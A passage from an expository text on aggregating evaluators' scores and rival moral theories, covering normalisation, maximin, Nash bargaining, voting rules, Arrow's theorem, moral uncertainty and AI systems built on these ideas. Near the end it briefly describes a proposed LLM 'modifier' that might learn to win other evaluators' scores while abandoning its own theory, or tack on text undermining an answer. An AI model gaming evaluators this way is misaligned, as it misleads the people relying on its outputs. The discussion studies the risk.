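This doesn't change the choice in the clinic, because E still has the highest equal-weight total, 2.12 against 1.57 for B. But the result can depend on a proposal that has no chance of winning. Suppose two evaluators score four proposals, and then someone submits a fifth, T.

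| Proposal | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Total without T | Total with T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| M | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P | 5 | 6 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| Q | 3 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| T | 10 | 0 | | 1.00 |

Without T, P wins. Adding T widens evaluator 1's range from 6 points to 10, so P's two-point lead over Q with that evaluator shrinks from 0.33 to 0.20. Q's three-point lead with evaluator 2 is still worth 0.30, so Q now wins, even though no evaluator has changed their mind about P or Q. Someone who wanted Q to win could therefore submit T to get that result.

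Adding a dominated proposal can have the same effect. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) imagine a grant-maker unsure between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. The two theories give cash transfers 10 and 10, leaflets promoting veganism 20 and 0, and eradicating a local disease 15 and 9. With min-max normalisation, the disease project wins with 1.4, against 1.0 for each of the others. Suppose the grant-maker then receives a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0. This widens the first theory's range from 10 to 70, which shrinks the normalised differences between its other scores, and cash transfers now beat the disease project by 1.86 to 1.83.

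Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that measuring the spread of scores only on the Pareto front avoids this. Filtering first would remove the rat experiments before they could affect the scales. But it wouldn't remove T, which is on the front because it is evaluator 1's favourite.

Tying the ends of each scale to descriptions is safer than tying them to the available proposals. On the rights scale, for example, 0 could mean that the clinic breaks every promise and 10 that it keeps them all. New proposals then can't change the scale. The staff would still have to argue that moving from one end to the other matters as much on rights as on welfare, but they could do so before seeing the proposals.

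### Maximin and shortfalls from the ideal

The maximin rule chooses the proposal with the highest value of

M(x) = the lowest of s₁(x), …, sₖ(x).

Maximin picks B, and it suits people who think that no standard should fare very badly. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) uses maximin to define a fair compromise between two parties, and describes a procedure that lets an outsider bring them to that compromise without knowing their preferences. According to the paper, any theory of compromise has to compare the parties' utilities, and maximin does so by comparing their levels.

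The rule also depends only on each proposal's lowest score. If E's rights score rose to 5.9, B would still win with three 6s against E's 8, 5.9 and 8. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which most people preferred the option with the larger total to the one that was best for the worst-off.

*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that helping someone who isn't the worst off may leave the lowest score unchanged. A proposal scoring 8, 6 and 6 would dominate B, but the two would tie under maximin. The usual fix, leximin, breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest.

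Ideal-point rules look at losses instead of levels. The ideal point z is made up of each evaluator's highest available score, which is (9, 9, 8) in the clinic. No proposal achieves it, so the staff look for one that comes close. The Chebyshev rule minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

T(x) = the largest of w₁(z₁ − s₁(x)), …, wₖ(zₖ − sₖ(x)).

With equal weights of 1, B falls short by 3, 3 and 2, so its largest shortfall is 3. E falls short by 1, 5 and 0, so its largest is 5. Someone who thinks a lost point on rights matters half as much as a lost point elsewhere could halve the weight on rights. E's largest shortfall would then be 2.5 and B's would still be 3, so E would win.

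Under the Chebyshev rule, changing the weights can make any proposal on the clinic's front win, including B. The rule's contours of equal score have a corner that fits into a dent in the front, unlike the flat contours of a weighted sum.

The Chebyshev rule has an advantage over maximin when evaluators differ in strictness. Stricter marking on welfare can change maximin's choice from B to E, but it would lower the ideal welfare score by the same amount as the proposals' welfare scores, so every shortfall would stay the same. The Chebyshev rule still requires a common unit, and the ideal point moves when someone submits a proposal that beats the current best score from any evaluator.

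### Equality by itself is not enough

Choosing the proposal with the most equal scores, as people who dislike A's mixture of 9 and 2 may want to do, can leave everyone worse off. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a guide for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, shows how. Suppose one option imposes costs of 1 and 2 on two people, and another imposes a cost of 3 on each. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, is 1/6 for the first option and 0 for the second. Minimising it therefore selects the second, which is worse for both people. Several other inequality measures have the same fault.

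In the clinic, B's three 6s and D's three 5s are both perfectly equal, so an inequality index can't tell them apart.

One repair is to subtract a penalty for inequality from the average score. Moore and colleagues discuss a rule of this kind, which in the clinic amounts to

(1 − α) × average score − α × average gap between two scores.

E has an average of 6.67 and an average gap of 2.67, while B has an average of 6 and no gap. E wins if α is below 0.2, and B wins if it is above. A large α brings back the original problem, because once α exceeds 1/3, scores of 5, 5 and 5 beat 5, 5 and 6, even though the second set dominates the first. The staff can prevent this by removing dominated proposals first or by keeping α small.

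### Thresholds and lexical priority

A threshold removes every proposal that scores below some minimum. If the staff require at least 4 on rights, A drops out, and E has the highest total of those left. If they require 5, E drops out too and B beats C by 18 to 16. If they require 7 from every evaluator, nothing is left and they need a fallback.

Engineers often maximise one criterion while setting minimums for the others. Suppose the staff maximise welfare and gradually raise the minimum for rights. They choose A until the minimum passes 2, then E until it passes 4, B until it passes 6 and C until it passes 9. This method finds all four proposals on the front, including the one that weighted sums miss.

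Thresholds suit obligations that have a cut-off, such as a legal minimum. Elsewhere they make small differences decisive. With a minimum of 4, a one-point error in E's rights score could eliminate E, however well it scored on welfare and fairness.

Lexical priority puts the criteria in order of importance and uses a later one only to break ties on those before it. C wins if rights come first, A wins if welfare does, and E wins if fairness does. B can't win because no evaluator ranks it highest.

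This rule suits someone who would not break a promise for any amount of welfare, and it needs no common unit. But few people would apply it consistently. C would win even if its welfare score were 0, and a proposal scoring 9.1 on rights and 0 on both welfare and fairness would beat C. Scores on a fine scale rarely tie, so the later criteria would hardly ever matter. It seems more reasonable to give rights priority only up to a threshold. If the staff require at least 5 on rights and then maximise welfare, they choose B.

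### The Nash product

John Nash's rule starts from a disagreement point d, which gives each evaluator's score if no agreement is reached. A proposal is eligible only if no evaluator scores it below that point. Among the eligible proposals, the rule chooses the one with the largest product of gains:

N(x) = (s₁(x) − d₁) × (s₂(x) − d₂) × … × (sₖ(x) − dₖ).

A product of gains responds to proportional changes. Measured from (2, 2, 2), switching from B to E raises the gains on welfare and fairness from 4 to 6 and cuts the gain on rights from 4 to 2. The product changes by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125, from 64 to 72, so E wins. Measured from (3, 3, 3), the same switch raises the gains on welfare and fairness from 3 to 5 but cuts the gain on rights from 3 to 1. The product falls from 27 to 25, so B wins.

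Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions, listed in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025):

- **Pareto optimality:** no available outcome dominates the solution.
- **Symmetry:** if the problem looks the same from every party's side, they all gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing outcomes that weren't chosen doesn't change the solution, provided the disagreement point stays the same.
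- **Invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities doesn't change the outcome.

The last condition is the main attraction for evaluators who share no unit.

The independence condition is more open to dispute. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces it and aims to give each party the same proportion of its greatest possible gain. In the clinic example, we can apply this by choosing the proposal whose lowest proportion is highest. With (2, 2, 2) as the disagreement point, B gives every evaluator at least 4/7 of its greatest possible gain, while E gives the rights evaluator only 2/7. B therefore wins, although the Nash product favours E from the same disagreement point.

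Nash's conditions single out his solution only if the parties can agree on lotteries as well as proposals. In the clinic, an 80% chance of E and a 20% chance of C would give average gains over (2, 2, 2) of 5, 3 and 5.2. Their product is 78, which is higher than E's 72. The rule therefore ranks this lottery above both of the proposals it might produce, which Harsanyi's second premise forbids. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves a more general result. If an arbitrator first ranks the alternatives in a way that meets the paper's rationality condition and then picks the best, this method can't reproduce either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

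The Nash product also fits between the plain sum and maximin in a family of rules described by Moore and colleagues, which has a setting α for aversion to inequality. For scores measured from zero, the usual formula maximises the total of s¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α), where s is a score. It gives the plain sum at α = 0, the Nash product at α = 1 (as a limit) and maximin as α grows without limit. At α = 2, this means minimising the total of 1/s, and E and B tie, since E's total is 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1/2 and B's is 3/6 = 1/2. E wins for lower values of α and B for higher ones.

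A proposal with a high product may still be unacceptable to some evaluators. If the rights evaluator objects to any score below 5, the Nash product with (2, 2, 2) as the baseline is still highest for E, which that evaluator scores at 4. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* therefore adds a penalty for proposals outside the range that all parties accept.

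### Bargaining between moral theories

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if they walked away. When the evaluators are moral theories, nobody can walk away. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt studied this case in detail. They treat each theory as a party to the bargain and use the decision-maker's credence in it as an exponent, so that a theory she finds more plausible has more influence:

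N(x) = (s₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × … × (sₖ(x) − dₖ)^pₖ.

With credences of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and a disagreement point of (2, 2, 2), the product is 4.00 for B, 3.69 for C and 3.10 for E. A weighted sum with the credences as weights ranks C first. A product can therefore rank a compromise such as B first even when one theory has most of the credence.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several disagreement points and find none of them clearly right. The clinic shows how much depends on this choice, even with equal credences:

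- **The worst score from each evaluator on the front.** This is (3, 2, 4), and E beats B by 40 to 24.
- **The current policy.** If the clinic now uses D, the point is (5, 5, 5), and only B is eligible.
- **A random dictator.** If the staff picked an evaluator at random and followed its favourite, the average scores would be 6.67, 5 and 5.67. No single proposal matches all three, so the staff would have to choose a lottery.

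Using the worst scores as the disagreement point also brings back the problem with irrelevant proposals. If someone submits F, the earlier proposal with scores of 0, 10 and 0, the disagreement point moves to (0, 2, 0). E's product is then 8 × 2 × 8 = 128 and B's is 6 × 4 × 6 = 144, so B replaces E as the winner, although F's own product is 0. Nash's independence condition doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the disagreement point stays fixed.

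Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the result depends on how choices are divided into separate decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also choose whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two moral theories, which score the combinations as follows.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
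| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If she bargains over both choices together, with (−10, −10) as the disagreement point, the combination worth 9 to both theories wins easily. If she bargains over each choice separately, each theory favors a different option, and under the rule she tosses a coin for each choice. Each theory then gets an average total of 0 instead of 9. The clinic's result could also depend on whether the staff decide this month's doses alone or together with next month's.

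They also question whether the Nash product favors the kind of compromise people want. Someone torn between poverty relief and animal welfare may want to split a donation, and the Nash product can recommend that. But it scores a weighted coin toss that sends all the money to one cause just as highly, and they doubt that people who want to split would be equally happy with the toss. On balance they tentatively prefer one version of the credence-weighted sum, though they think the Nash product resists fanaticism somewhat better.

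Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a different bargaining approach. They start from the intuition that someone torn between two theories should often divide her donations in proportion to her credences. But spending each theory's share on what that theory favours can fail badly. Suppose one theory favours paying for extra births and the other favours preventing them. If half the money goes to each, the effects cancel out, although buying bed nets against malaria would have been better according to both theories.

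In another of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty canaries in another, and a flood is coming. One theory values a canary's life as much as a giraffe's, and the other values it a quarter as much. Blocking the giraffes' shaft scores 10 and 10, blocking the canaries' shaft 20 and 5, and blocking neither 16 and 8. Partly blocking both would kill all the animals, scoring 0 and 0. Blocking the canaries' shaft has the highest sum, 25 against 24 for blocking neither. Blocking neither has the highest Nash product from (0, 0), 128 against 100 for blocking either shaft. Kaczmarek and colleagues would object to the sum because it assumes that the two theories' points measure the same thing.

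### What people call the best compromise

Moore and colleagues tested whether people's judgements fit the sum or the product. They recruited US adults on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to choose the "best compromise" between three proposals affecting three equal groups. The proposals shortened waits or journeys for medical appointments, made visits cheaper, or lengthened lives. Each condition had 102 participants, who saw the numbers alone or with one or two kinds of chart.

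In one scenario, a proposal saved the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saved each of them $51. The first has the larger sum, $203 against $153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201.

When the Nash product and the sum favored different options and there were no charts, 116 of 216 responses matched the product and 37 matched the sum. With charts, 145 to 165 matched the product and 24 to 38 matched the sum. More responses matched the product even with a chart designed to make the sums easy to see. The charts seem to have helped people understand the numbers. Without them, only 56 of 132 responses picked the option that both rules favored, not much above the third expected from guessing.

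These results are strong evidence against the plain sum as an account of what people mean by a compromise, but weaker evidence for the product. All the outcomes in the main set of scenarios were 1, 51 or 101. With these values, the sum and the product can pick different clear winners only when one proposal gives the three groups 1, 101 and 101 in some order and another gives 51 to each. The product favours the three 51s, but so does maximin, and so would a simple preference for equality.

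Moore and colleagues found the same trend in a second set with more varied numbers, and they report that people also preferred the product's choice to maximin's when the two differed. Their inequality-penalised sum was harder to distinguish from the product. At two settings of the penalty, the two rules always selected the same option, so the experiment couldn't separate them.

The wording may also matter, since people asked for the best compromise might pick a more even result than people asked for the best policy. Only 20% of those who took the qualifying test passed it, and all of them lived in the United States. The scenarios concerned benefits to groups of people, whereas the clinic's columns stand for moral standards. The study also multiplied the raw outcomes, so it doesn't show which disagreement point people would use, and the choice between B and E depends on that point.

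The choice between sum and product may rarely matter in practice. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to three existing datasets of moral judgements. The rules disagreed in 89 of 12,600 cases in the first, 3 of 291 in the second and 1,521 of 98,694 in the third (about 1.5%, though the paper prints 15%). Moore and colleagues call these figures rough because they depend heavily on how one turns judgements into numbers.

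### Choosing the rule before seeing the winner

Hall and colleagues recommend deciding first which comparisons between the scores are meaningful. They consider rules that meet three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, its ranking of two options must depend only on the scores of those two, and tiny changes in the scores mustn't cause sudden reversals between options that are far apart. What the designer can compare then largely determines the rule:

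- If only levels are comparable, so that one can say who is worse off but not by how much, the rule must look at a single position, such as the lowest, middle or highest score, provided it treats everyone alike. Adding a preference for transfers from the better off to the worse off leaves only maximin.
- If differences are comparable but levels aren't, only weighted sums remain.
- If each evaluator has its own scale, the only rules left copy a single evaluator. Allowing the ranking to depend on one fixed benchmark as well makes the Nash product possible.
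- If both levels and differences are comparable, the rule can combine the average with a penalty for inequality.

Thresholds fail the third condition because a tiny change in one score can eliminate a proposal. Min-max normalisation and the Chebyshev rule fail the second condition when they take their reference points from the available proposals.

The clinic's choice therefore depends on what the evaluators meant by their numbers. If a 4 is equally bad in every column but the gaps between scores mean little, the staff have a case for maximin, which selects B. If a point is worth the same everywhere, they have a case for the equal-weight sum, which selects E. If neither is true, they need a disagreement point they can defend without considering which proposal it favours. Hall and colleagues ask designers to publish these assumptions along with the rule, so that the people affected can challenge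 them.

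## Choosing from rankings or from credences in moral theories

The clinic's staff may not trust the sizes of the scores. The rights evaluator may be sure that C is better than B, and B better than E, but not by how much. The staff then have only three rankings of the four proposals on the front.

| | Welfare | Rights | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | C | E |
| 2nd | E | B | B |
| 3rd | B | E | A |
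| 4th | C | A | C |

### Majority rule and the Borda count

Under pairwise majority, one proposal beats another if more evaluators prefer it. In the k-dominance example, E beats each other proposal on two of the three criteria, so it wins every vote two to one.

The proposals can be ordered A, E, B, C, from the one that does most for welfare to the one that keeps most promises. Each evaluator has a favourite in this order and ranks proposals lower as they get further from it in either direction. When rankings are "single-peaked" in this way and the number of evaluators is odd, the middle favourite beats every rival. The favourites here are A, E and C, so E wins.

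The Borda count gives a proposal one point for every proposal an evaluator ranks below it, and half a point for every tie. E gets 6 points, B 5, A 4 and C 3, so E wins under both rules.

If the staff forget to remove D, majority rule still chooses E, which beats D by two votes to one. But the Borda count now gives B and E 8 points each. If someone also submits a proposal G that scores 4, 5 and 4, lower than B on every score, B wins the Borda count by 11 points to 10.

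All three evaluators rank B above D and G, so B gains three points from each of those two proposals. E gains only two from each, because the rights evaluator ranks E below both. Each dominated proposal of this kind therefore raises B by one point relative to E. Filtering first removes these proposals, but proposals on the front can have the same effect. For example, one that scores 9, 5 and 0 would join the front and bring B and E level at 7 points each.

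### Majority cycles

Majority rule can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose the lottery in B turns out to be illegal, and a closer look at the other proposals lowers E's rights score from 4 to 1 and raises C's fairness score from 4 to 6.

| | Welfare | Rights | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | A | C | E |
| 2nd | E | A | C |
| 3rd | C | E | A |

A now beats E on welfare and rights, E beats C on welfare and fairness, and C beats A on rights and fairness. All three tie under the Borda count, with 3 points each.

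If the staff vote on two proposals at a time and keep the winner, the proposal that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. The staff could even choose a dominated proposal. Suppose the list also includes A′, a version of A that scores half a point lower with every evaluator. C beats A, E beats C, and then A′ beats E on welfare and rights. A′ wins, although every evaluator prefers A.

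### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem shares three conditions with Gibbard's oligarchy theorem: the Pareto condition, unrestricted domain (the rule works for every combination of rankings) and independence of irrelevant alternatives (the verdict on two proposals depends only on how the evaluators rank those two). Arrow's other two conditions are stricter than Gibbard's:

- **Transitive ranking:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Ties must therefore be transitive too.
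- **No dictator:** there is no evaluator whose every preference the rule must follow, whatever the others prefer.

No rule that combines the rankings of two or more evaluators over at least three proposals can meet all five conditions.

| Rule | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|
| Copy one evaluator | No dictator |
| Use the same fixed ranking whatever the evaluators prefer | Pareto condition |
| Pairwise majority | Transitive ranking |
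| Pairwise majority, but only for single-peaked rankings | Unrestricted domain |
| Pareto extension rule | Transitive ranking, because of its ties |
| Borda count | Independence |
| Copeland's rule, which counts pairwise wins | Independence |

For the clinic, independence is probably the best condition to give up. Filtering out dominated proposals first stops them from influencing the choice, and theirs is the hardest kind of irrelevant influence to defend. A cycle leaves the staff without a decision, and giving up the Pareto condition seems hard to justify in a method that starts by removing dominated proposals.

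### Learning the preferences of a million people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried to automate such votes for self-driving cars. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website, who chose between accidents with different victims. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect people's choices between pairs of alternatives.
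2. Learn a model of each person's preferences over all possible alternatives.
3. Combine these into one model of society's preferences.
4. When a dilemma arises, use that model to predict how people would rank the options, and apply a voting rule.

The last step is only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

In the main model of Noothigattu and colleagues, each alternative has an average appeal, and its appeal to individual voters varies randomly around that average, with the same spread for every alternative. They prove that the alternative with the highest average appeal wins or ties under any rule that treats voters alike, treats alternatives alike and never penalises an alternative for moving up in the rankings. The Borda count, Copeland's rule and plurality voting (the alternative with the most first places wins) all meet these conditions, so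 the designers don't have to choose between them.

This agreement comes from the model, which can't represent a majority cycle. The clinic's cycle would require A's average appeal to exceed E's, E's to exceed C's, and C's to exceed A's, which is impossible. The third step reduces society's preferences to one number for each alternative before the car holds a vote. Someone who objects to the car's choices should therefore look at how the designers combined the individual models.

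Without such a model, the rules can disagree. One example in the paper has two voters and five alternatives. The first voter ranks them x, u, v, y, w, and the second ranks them y, w, x, u, v. The Borda count chooses x by 6 points to y's 5. If u and v become unavailable, it chooses y by 3 to 2. Both voters rank x above u and v, and y above w, so filtering first would leave only x and y, which tie. The Borda count therefore picked a winner in each case only because it included alternatives that neither voter should want.

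Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, study two ways in which one proposal can be collectively better than another. A majority of evaluators may rank it above the other. Or it may have what they call position dominance, which means it has at least as many first places as the other, at least as many places in the top two, and so on down the ranking. The two criteria can conflict, as in this example with eleven evaluators.

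| Evaluators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | X | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

X beats both Y and Z by six votes to five, so any rule that elects a majority winner chooses X. But Y has more first places than X (5 against 4) and more places in the top two (9 against 8), so any rule that gives more points for higher places chooses Y.

In the clinic example, filtering has the further benefit of leaving one proposal, E, that position-dominates the others. E matches or beats each of the other three proposals on the front at every cut-off, so every rule of this kind chooses it. If D stays on the list, E still has more first places than B, but B is in the top three with all three evaluators and E with only two, so the winner depends on how many points each place is worth.

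Fioravanti and colleagues also show that, when majority preferences can form cycles, seven well-known rules may choose one proposal and reject another that beats or ties with it. These conflicts disappear under a broad family of models similar to Noothigattu and colleagues'. Fioravanti and colleagues think this agreement helps justify the chosen alternative, but it does so only if the model describes the voters well, because the model's assumptions exclude the cases where the rules disagree.

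### Following one theory or one option

The staff may instead treat the evaluators as rival moral theories and estimate how likely each is to be correct. Suppose they give the welfare theory a credence of 0.2, the rights theory 0.45 and the fairness theory 0.35. The main rules for deciding under moral uncertainty then lead to different choices.

| Rule | What it needs from each theory | Choice |
|---|---|---|
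| Follow the most credible theory | A ranking, from one theory only | C |
| Choose the option most likely to be permissible | A verdict on which options are permissible | C or B |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Scores in a unit shared with other theories | E |
| Variance voting | Meaningful differences between its own scores | E |
| Moral parliament | Enough detail to bargain with other theories | B, if the delegates agree |

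Newberry and Ord (2021) call the first rule "My Favourite Theory" in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. It satisfies the Pareto condition because if every theory prefers one proposal to another, so does the favourite. However, if the favourite is indifferent between two proposals, the rule might select a dominated one, so the staff should still filter out dominated proposals first.

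The main problem is that the result depends on how finely one divides theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread equally over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. Each version has only 9%, so the rule follows egoism. In the clinic, the rights theory might split into two versions that disagree about something irrelevant to this choice, with a credence of 0.225 each. The fairness theory would then be the favourite, and the choice would change from C to E.

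"My Favourite Option" avoids this by adding up the credences in the theories that permit an option. If each theory permits only its top-ranked proposal, C wins with 0.45, however many versions of the rights theory there are. If each permits anything that scores at least 6, B wins, because all three theories permit it. When each theory permits only its best options, the rule never chooses a proposal that every theory considers worse than another. With a cut-off, it may treat such a proposal as equal to the better one, because every theory permits both.

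Neither rule takes account of stakes, meaning how much the choice matters according to each theory. In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare counts, which permits only the pie. She has 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine, and 10% in a view that counts all animals, which permits only the curry. The last 20% goes to a strict rule against pork, which permits both the linguine and the curry. Her favourite theory favours the pie, but her favourite option is the linguine, which is permitted by views with a combined credence of 50%. On the human-welfare view, only a slightly less enjoyable dinner is at stake, while on the others it is a slaughtered animal or a broken prohibition. It therefore seems wrong to weight the views by credence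 alone.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known rule that does account for stakes is the credence-weighted sum, which adds up each theory's score for an option, weighted by the credence in that theory. Philosophers call this score the option's "choiceworthiness" according to the theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the rule at book length in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Newberry and Ord think it would probably recommend that Kira order the lentil curry, the only dish with no animal in it.

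In the clinic example, E scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.35 × 8 = 6.2, against 6.05 for C, 6 for B and 4.45 for A. Splitting a theory into several versions with the same scores does not change these totals. The rule satisfies the Pareto condition as long as each theory's credence is positive and stays the same across proposals, unlike the credences in Szabo and Modgil's model.

But a theory that almost nobody believes can decide the result if it assigns enormous stakes to the choice. Suppose the staff give a credence of 0.01 to a theory under which reserving doses by district is an atrocity, and reduce their other credences slightly to make room. The new theory gives E a score of −1,000 and every other option 0. E's expected score falls to about −3.9, and C wins. Any score for E below about −15 would also have made C win. If the wrong is infinitely bad under the theory, even a credence of one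 in a billion decides the result.

Some theories hold that many options can't be compared with each other. On one interpretation, even a tiny credence in such a theory leaves the expected totals undefined. The rule also assumes that we can compare the badness of a broken promise under one theory with the value of a year of life under another, which many philosophers doubt.

### Variance voting

Variance voting tries to avoid that comparison. It measures how far each option is above or below a theory's average, and divides the distance by the standard deviation σ of that theory's scores:

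V(x) = C₁(s₁(x) − μ₁)/σ₁ + … + Cₖ(sₖ(x) − μₖ)/σₖ.

Here C is the credence in a theory and μ is its average score. For the proposals on the clinic's front, the standard deviations are 2.29 for welfare, 2.59 for rights and 1.48 for fairness. Proposal E wins with 0.45, followed by B with 0.15, C with −0.07 and A with −0.52. The theory with the −1,000 score no longer decides the result, because dividing by its large standard deviation shrinks its contribution to less than 0.02 for any proposal.

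The Pareto condition holds because each theory's scores keep their order, but independence fails. Suppose someone submits a proposal H with scores of 0, 4 and 0, and both B and E dominate it. H increases the spread of the welfare and fairness scores and slightly reduces the spread of the rights scores, so the rights theory gains influence. E led C by 0.51 and now trails it by 0.12. Filtering out dominated proposals first prevents this, as it does with min-max normalisation.

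With only two options, variance voting ignores stakes. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap between the options the same for every theory that isn't indifferent, whether the original gap was 0.1 or 9. Kyle Bogosian has suggested measuring each theory's spread over a fixed, representative set of actions instead. This would solve the problem and make H irrelevant, but somebody would have to choose the set.

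Some theories only rank options, and the usual proposal is to give them Borda-style scores before normalising. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, built such a system from three language models, trained on examples labelled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They gave the theories equal credence and measured the spread only over the options being compared, because they thought a representative set of options would be hard to select. On a test of commonsense moral judgements, the combined system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate models.

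That improvement is weak evidence for the rule, because combining several imperfect classifiers often improves accuracy, and agreement with common sense doesn't show that a system handles moral uncertainty well. Takeshita and colleagues also had three philosophy PhD students judge pairs of actions. With only two options and equal credences, the method reduces to a majority vote among the three models, unless one of them rates both options the same. The combination gave acceptable answers for 14 of 16 pairs, compared with 13 for Delphi, an earlier system trained on commonsense judgements. The students said neither system would help an expert, because neither gave reasons.

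### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that someone uncertain between moral theories could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In Newberry and Ord's development of the idea, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before each casts one vote. Under their preferred system, proportional chances voting, an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being chosen. A theory's delegates therefore can't guarantee that their favourite option wins even with 51% of the seats, so they have a reason to bargain.

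In the clinic, if the delegates made no deals, C would have a 45% chance of being chosen, E 35% and A 20%. The expected scores would be 5.95 on welfare, 5.85 on rights and 5.6 on fairness. B scores 6 on all three, so the outcome would be better by every theory if all the delegates voted for B. No other single proposal beats the random vote on all three. This is much like the bargaining between theories described earlier, with the random vote as the disagreement point.

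Without a deal, the parliament can violate the Pareto condition even though every proposal that the random vote could choose is on the front, because the random vote itself is worse than B by every theory's standard. A deal to vote for B works only if the delegates can hold each other to it, because the fairness delegates do better by voting for E if the others vote for B. If the delegates can agree on lotteries, they may prefer the earlier 60–40 lottery between E and C, which is at least as good as B by every theory's standard.

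We therefore can't easily predict what a parliament would decide without specifying what its delegates can propose and enforce. When the staff can divide a resource, they could give each theory its share outright. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

### Training an agent on several theories

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) applied some of these ideas to agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each moral theory has its own reward function. They tested the agents in simple grid worlds based on trolley problems, where saving some people may require harming someone else.

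If the theories share a unit, the agent can maximise the credence-weighted sum of their rewards. For theories without a shared unit, Ecoffet and Lehman propose two voting methods. The first, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget to spend on votes for or against actions over the whole episode, and weights the votes by credence. The name refers to Nash equilibrium, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy, not to the Nash product.

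Nash voting has two flaws because the agents representing the theories vote tactically. An agent has no reason to save its budget in an episode where little is at stake, so raising the stakes for its theory doesn't increase that theory's influence. An agent whose theory only slightly prefers one action may also use its whole budget on that action, so a compromise that is nobody's first choice can't win. In the clinic example, this would rule out B. The agents also often failed to reach a stable equilibrium.

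The second method is variance voting, adapted to a series of decisions. For each theory, the method estimates the total future reward from an action, assuming the agent follows the compromise policy afterwards. It then measures the spread of these estimates across all the situations the agent is likely to meet. A theory therefore has less influence in a situation where its estimates differ little between the actions, even if there are only two.

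In a "doomsday" version of the trolley problem, though, adding an action changed which of the original actions variance voting chose. Nash voting was more resistant to this. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting satisfies independence but not the Pareto condition. A designer who chooses Nash voting for its independence would need to check that the agent doesn't take an action that every theory ranks below the same available alternative.

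### Parliaments of language models

Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose an "Automated Parliament" in which each delegate consists of three AI models. The generator answers a question from the standpoint of the delegate's theory. The modifier revises other delegates' answers to suit the delegate's theory while keeping them acceptable to those delegates. The evaluator scores each answer from 0 to 1.

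Each answer passes through all the other delegates' modifiers, and the system then picks the answer with the highest credence-weighted total score. Despite the name, the final step maximizes expected choiceworthiness rather than taking a vote. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 prevents the stakes under any one theory from being enormous, but it also assumes that a full point is equally important under every theory.

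A modifier might learn to write answers that score well with the other evaluators but no longer reflect its own theory. To prevent this, the designers would reward it for a winning answer only if its own evaluator gives that answer a high enough score. They also worry that a modifier might keep the original text and only add that following that text would be immoral.

Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human scores for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, then had them score 20 more. The total squared errors were 2.98, 3.39 and 3.78. Without the examples, and with one score per answer covering all three theories, the errors were 4.60, 12.23 and 10.6. They call this strong evidence that separate scores match human ethics better.

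The comparison is unfair because only the parliament's evaluators saw the examples. The baseline was also weak. Using the average of the three human scores for each test answer as the score for all three theories gives a total error of about 2.8, lower than any of the parliament's results. The test therefore doesn't show that these evaluators could tell the theories apart, which they would need to do to represent them.

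Letting the delegates talk could also give one theory more influence than its credence warrants. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that when identical language-model agents discussed moral dilemmas, their verdicts became more utilitarian. Human groups show a similar shift, but in most of the models it seemed to have different causes. The designers could check for such a shift by comparing the delegates' scores before and after the discussion.

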